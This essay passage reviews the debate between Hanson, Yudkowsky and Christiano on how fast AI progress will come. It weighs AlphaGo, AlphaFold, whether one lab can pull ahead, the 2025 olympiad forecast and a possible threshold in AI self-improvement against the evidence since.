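Language models have since tested that assumption, and Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long. The same general models have improved quickly at mathematics, programming and office work at the same time. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which discarded human knowledge, these models were first trained on an enormous amount of it. Their success is therefore evidence that machines can absorb accumulated human skill quickly, but much weaker evidence that they can do without it.

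In a 2025 essay on the "era of experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton made the bolder forecast that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. AlphaZero is one of their examples, but most work lacks the perfect simulator that AlphaZero had.

### Whether one laboratory can pull ahead

Yudkowsky also argued that DeepMind's lead in Go contradicted Hanson's picture of many firms sharing their progress. He thought that if nobody else could quickly build an AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's unusual skill at using published ideas, or both.

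Hanson had already argued that a small, secretive team can make a big advance in one product, but that such advances are rare and most of the value in any industry comes from many small improvements. A country's economy combines thousands of products, so no single advance changes its total output very much. Hanson thought general AI would grow in the same way, and asked for a dataset showing that AI projects produce larger and more general advances than other software. A few famous victories can't replace such a dataset, because projects that improve a product by only 2% don't make headlines.

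Results since then mostly favour Hanson on this point. Volunteers took about 16 months to turn DeepMind's published method into a chess champion. Willison points out in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI got the same score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving the same five problems and failing on the sixth. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits OpenAI's result to three people working for two months, so a small team could still reach the front. But they were building on a large company's models, and a rival matched the result in the same week.

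In 2026 the lead among general models has passed back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI. A lead of a few months is small by the standards of most industries, but it would matter much more if the leading system could speed up its own development in that time, which was Yudkowsky's original concern.

### Whether investment smooths progress

Christiano argues that AlphaGo leapt ahead because hardly anyone had been working on Go. A well-funded team can make several years of progress at once on a problem that only a few people have worked on part-time. If thousands of people are competing, they find the easy improvements early, and each new system is only a little better than the last. Christiano therefore expected far fewer leaps like AlphaGo's once investment in AI reached hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

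Comparing the two games supports Christiano's argument. DeepMind applied nearly the same method to both, and got about 11 years ahead of the trend in Go but only about one year ahead in chess, where programmers had worked hard for decades. The difference could also have other causes. Chess may have been closer to perfect play, and traditional search suits chess much better than Go, where counting pieces is a poor way to judge who is ahead.

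During the debate, Christiano asked Yudkowsky what a graph of chess strength over time should look like. Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise a little faster around Deep Blue, level off, and then jump with AlphaZero, though he had no firm view. He added that DeepMind had been aiming for generality rather than the strongest possible chess program. AI Impacts similarly suggested that AlphaZero may have been a discontinuity in the number of games one system could master, but the group hadn't checked whether anyone had seriously worked on that before.

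Yudkowsky mainly objected that people can nearly always find a smooth curve afterwards. AlphaGo used mostly known techniques, so a graph of AI technology would show little change in 2015, while a graph of Go strength showed a jump. He suspected that people had chosen in hindsight to measure progress in stones so that AlphaGo would look ordinary. Christiano replied that the graph measured in stones dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

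The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, argues that progress often comes from a series of methods, each of which improves quickly and then stalls. Go programs based on plain tree search had stalled, and they still can't beat the best humans. If AlphaGo put Go back on its old trend line, it did so because someone had found a new method, and the earlier trend didn't guarantee that anyone would.

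Gwern also pointed out that a smooth measure may not show when a useful ability will appear. Language models got steadily better at predicting text, but nobody could tell from the curve when they would start writing working programs. Christiano offered to make predictions about anything measurable, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does, and complained that Yudkowsky would not name a measure on which he expected a jump.

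Yudkowsky's other favourite example was AlphaFold. Thompson and colleagues link each tenfold increase in compute to a gain of 6.7 points on the protein contest's 100-point scale, so more compute might explain much of AlphaFold 2's success. However, they found compute figures for only five systems in about 200 papers, and the figure for the first AlphaFold was an estimate. That is too little data to say whether AlphaFold 2 broke the trend after accounting for compute.

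### The olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement that would be settled soon. In *imo challenge bet with eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, under conditions close to those for human contestants. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

They also worked out how much the result should change observers' trust in each forecaster. If one forecaster gave an event a 16% chance and the other gave it 8%, observers should double their relative trust in the first if it happens, because the first considered it twice as likely. If it doesn't happen, relative trust in the second should rise by only about 10%, because the second gave that outcome 92% and the first gave it 84%. Christiano warned that neither of them had thought about the olympiad very carefully,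 so it would be reasonable to update less.

When the two companies' models reached gold level in July 2025, one commenter thought the result did not yet meet the forecast's exact terms but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it showed the ability existed by the deadline. Either way, Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

The IMO result is much weaker evidence of a sudden jump. The new models solved only one more problem than AlphaProof and its partner system had the year before, though they worked much faster. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *openai claims imo gold medal*, describes AI mastering a series of maths tests, each with problems that take a top human about ten times as long as those in the previous test, from 0.1 minutes to 1, then 10, then 100. Progress can be both very fast and smooth. The forecast tested Christiano's view of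 how fast progress would be, while most of the debate had been about whether it would be smooth or sudden.

AI Impacts' method is hard to apply to the newest general models because the tests used on them are so recent. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, had no earlier trend to compare a jump with, and it can't measure much further progress now that the best score is close to 100%.

### A possible threshold in self-improvement

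Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that when AI does AI research, a small improvement could have an enormous effect. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, almost none are left after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times the size of the last, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start, even though the two reactor designs would look almost the same on a graph.

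Christiano answered that people will already be using AI that is mediocre at improving AI before there is AI that is very good at it. Alexander doubted the comparison to a nuclear reaction for another reason. Neutrons disappear unless the reaction replaces them, but a discovery about AI remains even if the next one is slow to arrive. Christiano did agree that progress would be extremely fast if AI research turned out to be like AlphaZero's training.

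So far, AI systems have started by helping with part of the research, as Christiano expected. OpenAI's agents already finish some research tasks on their own but fail at many others. There could still be a threshold later, particularly if the last tasks that need people keep the whole process slow.

The two also disagreed less than their arguments suggest. Christiano calls a transition gradual if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one; doubling currently takes about 25 years. He put the chance of a faster transition at about one in three. After the debate, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a gradual transition at 69%, about four points lower than before.
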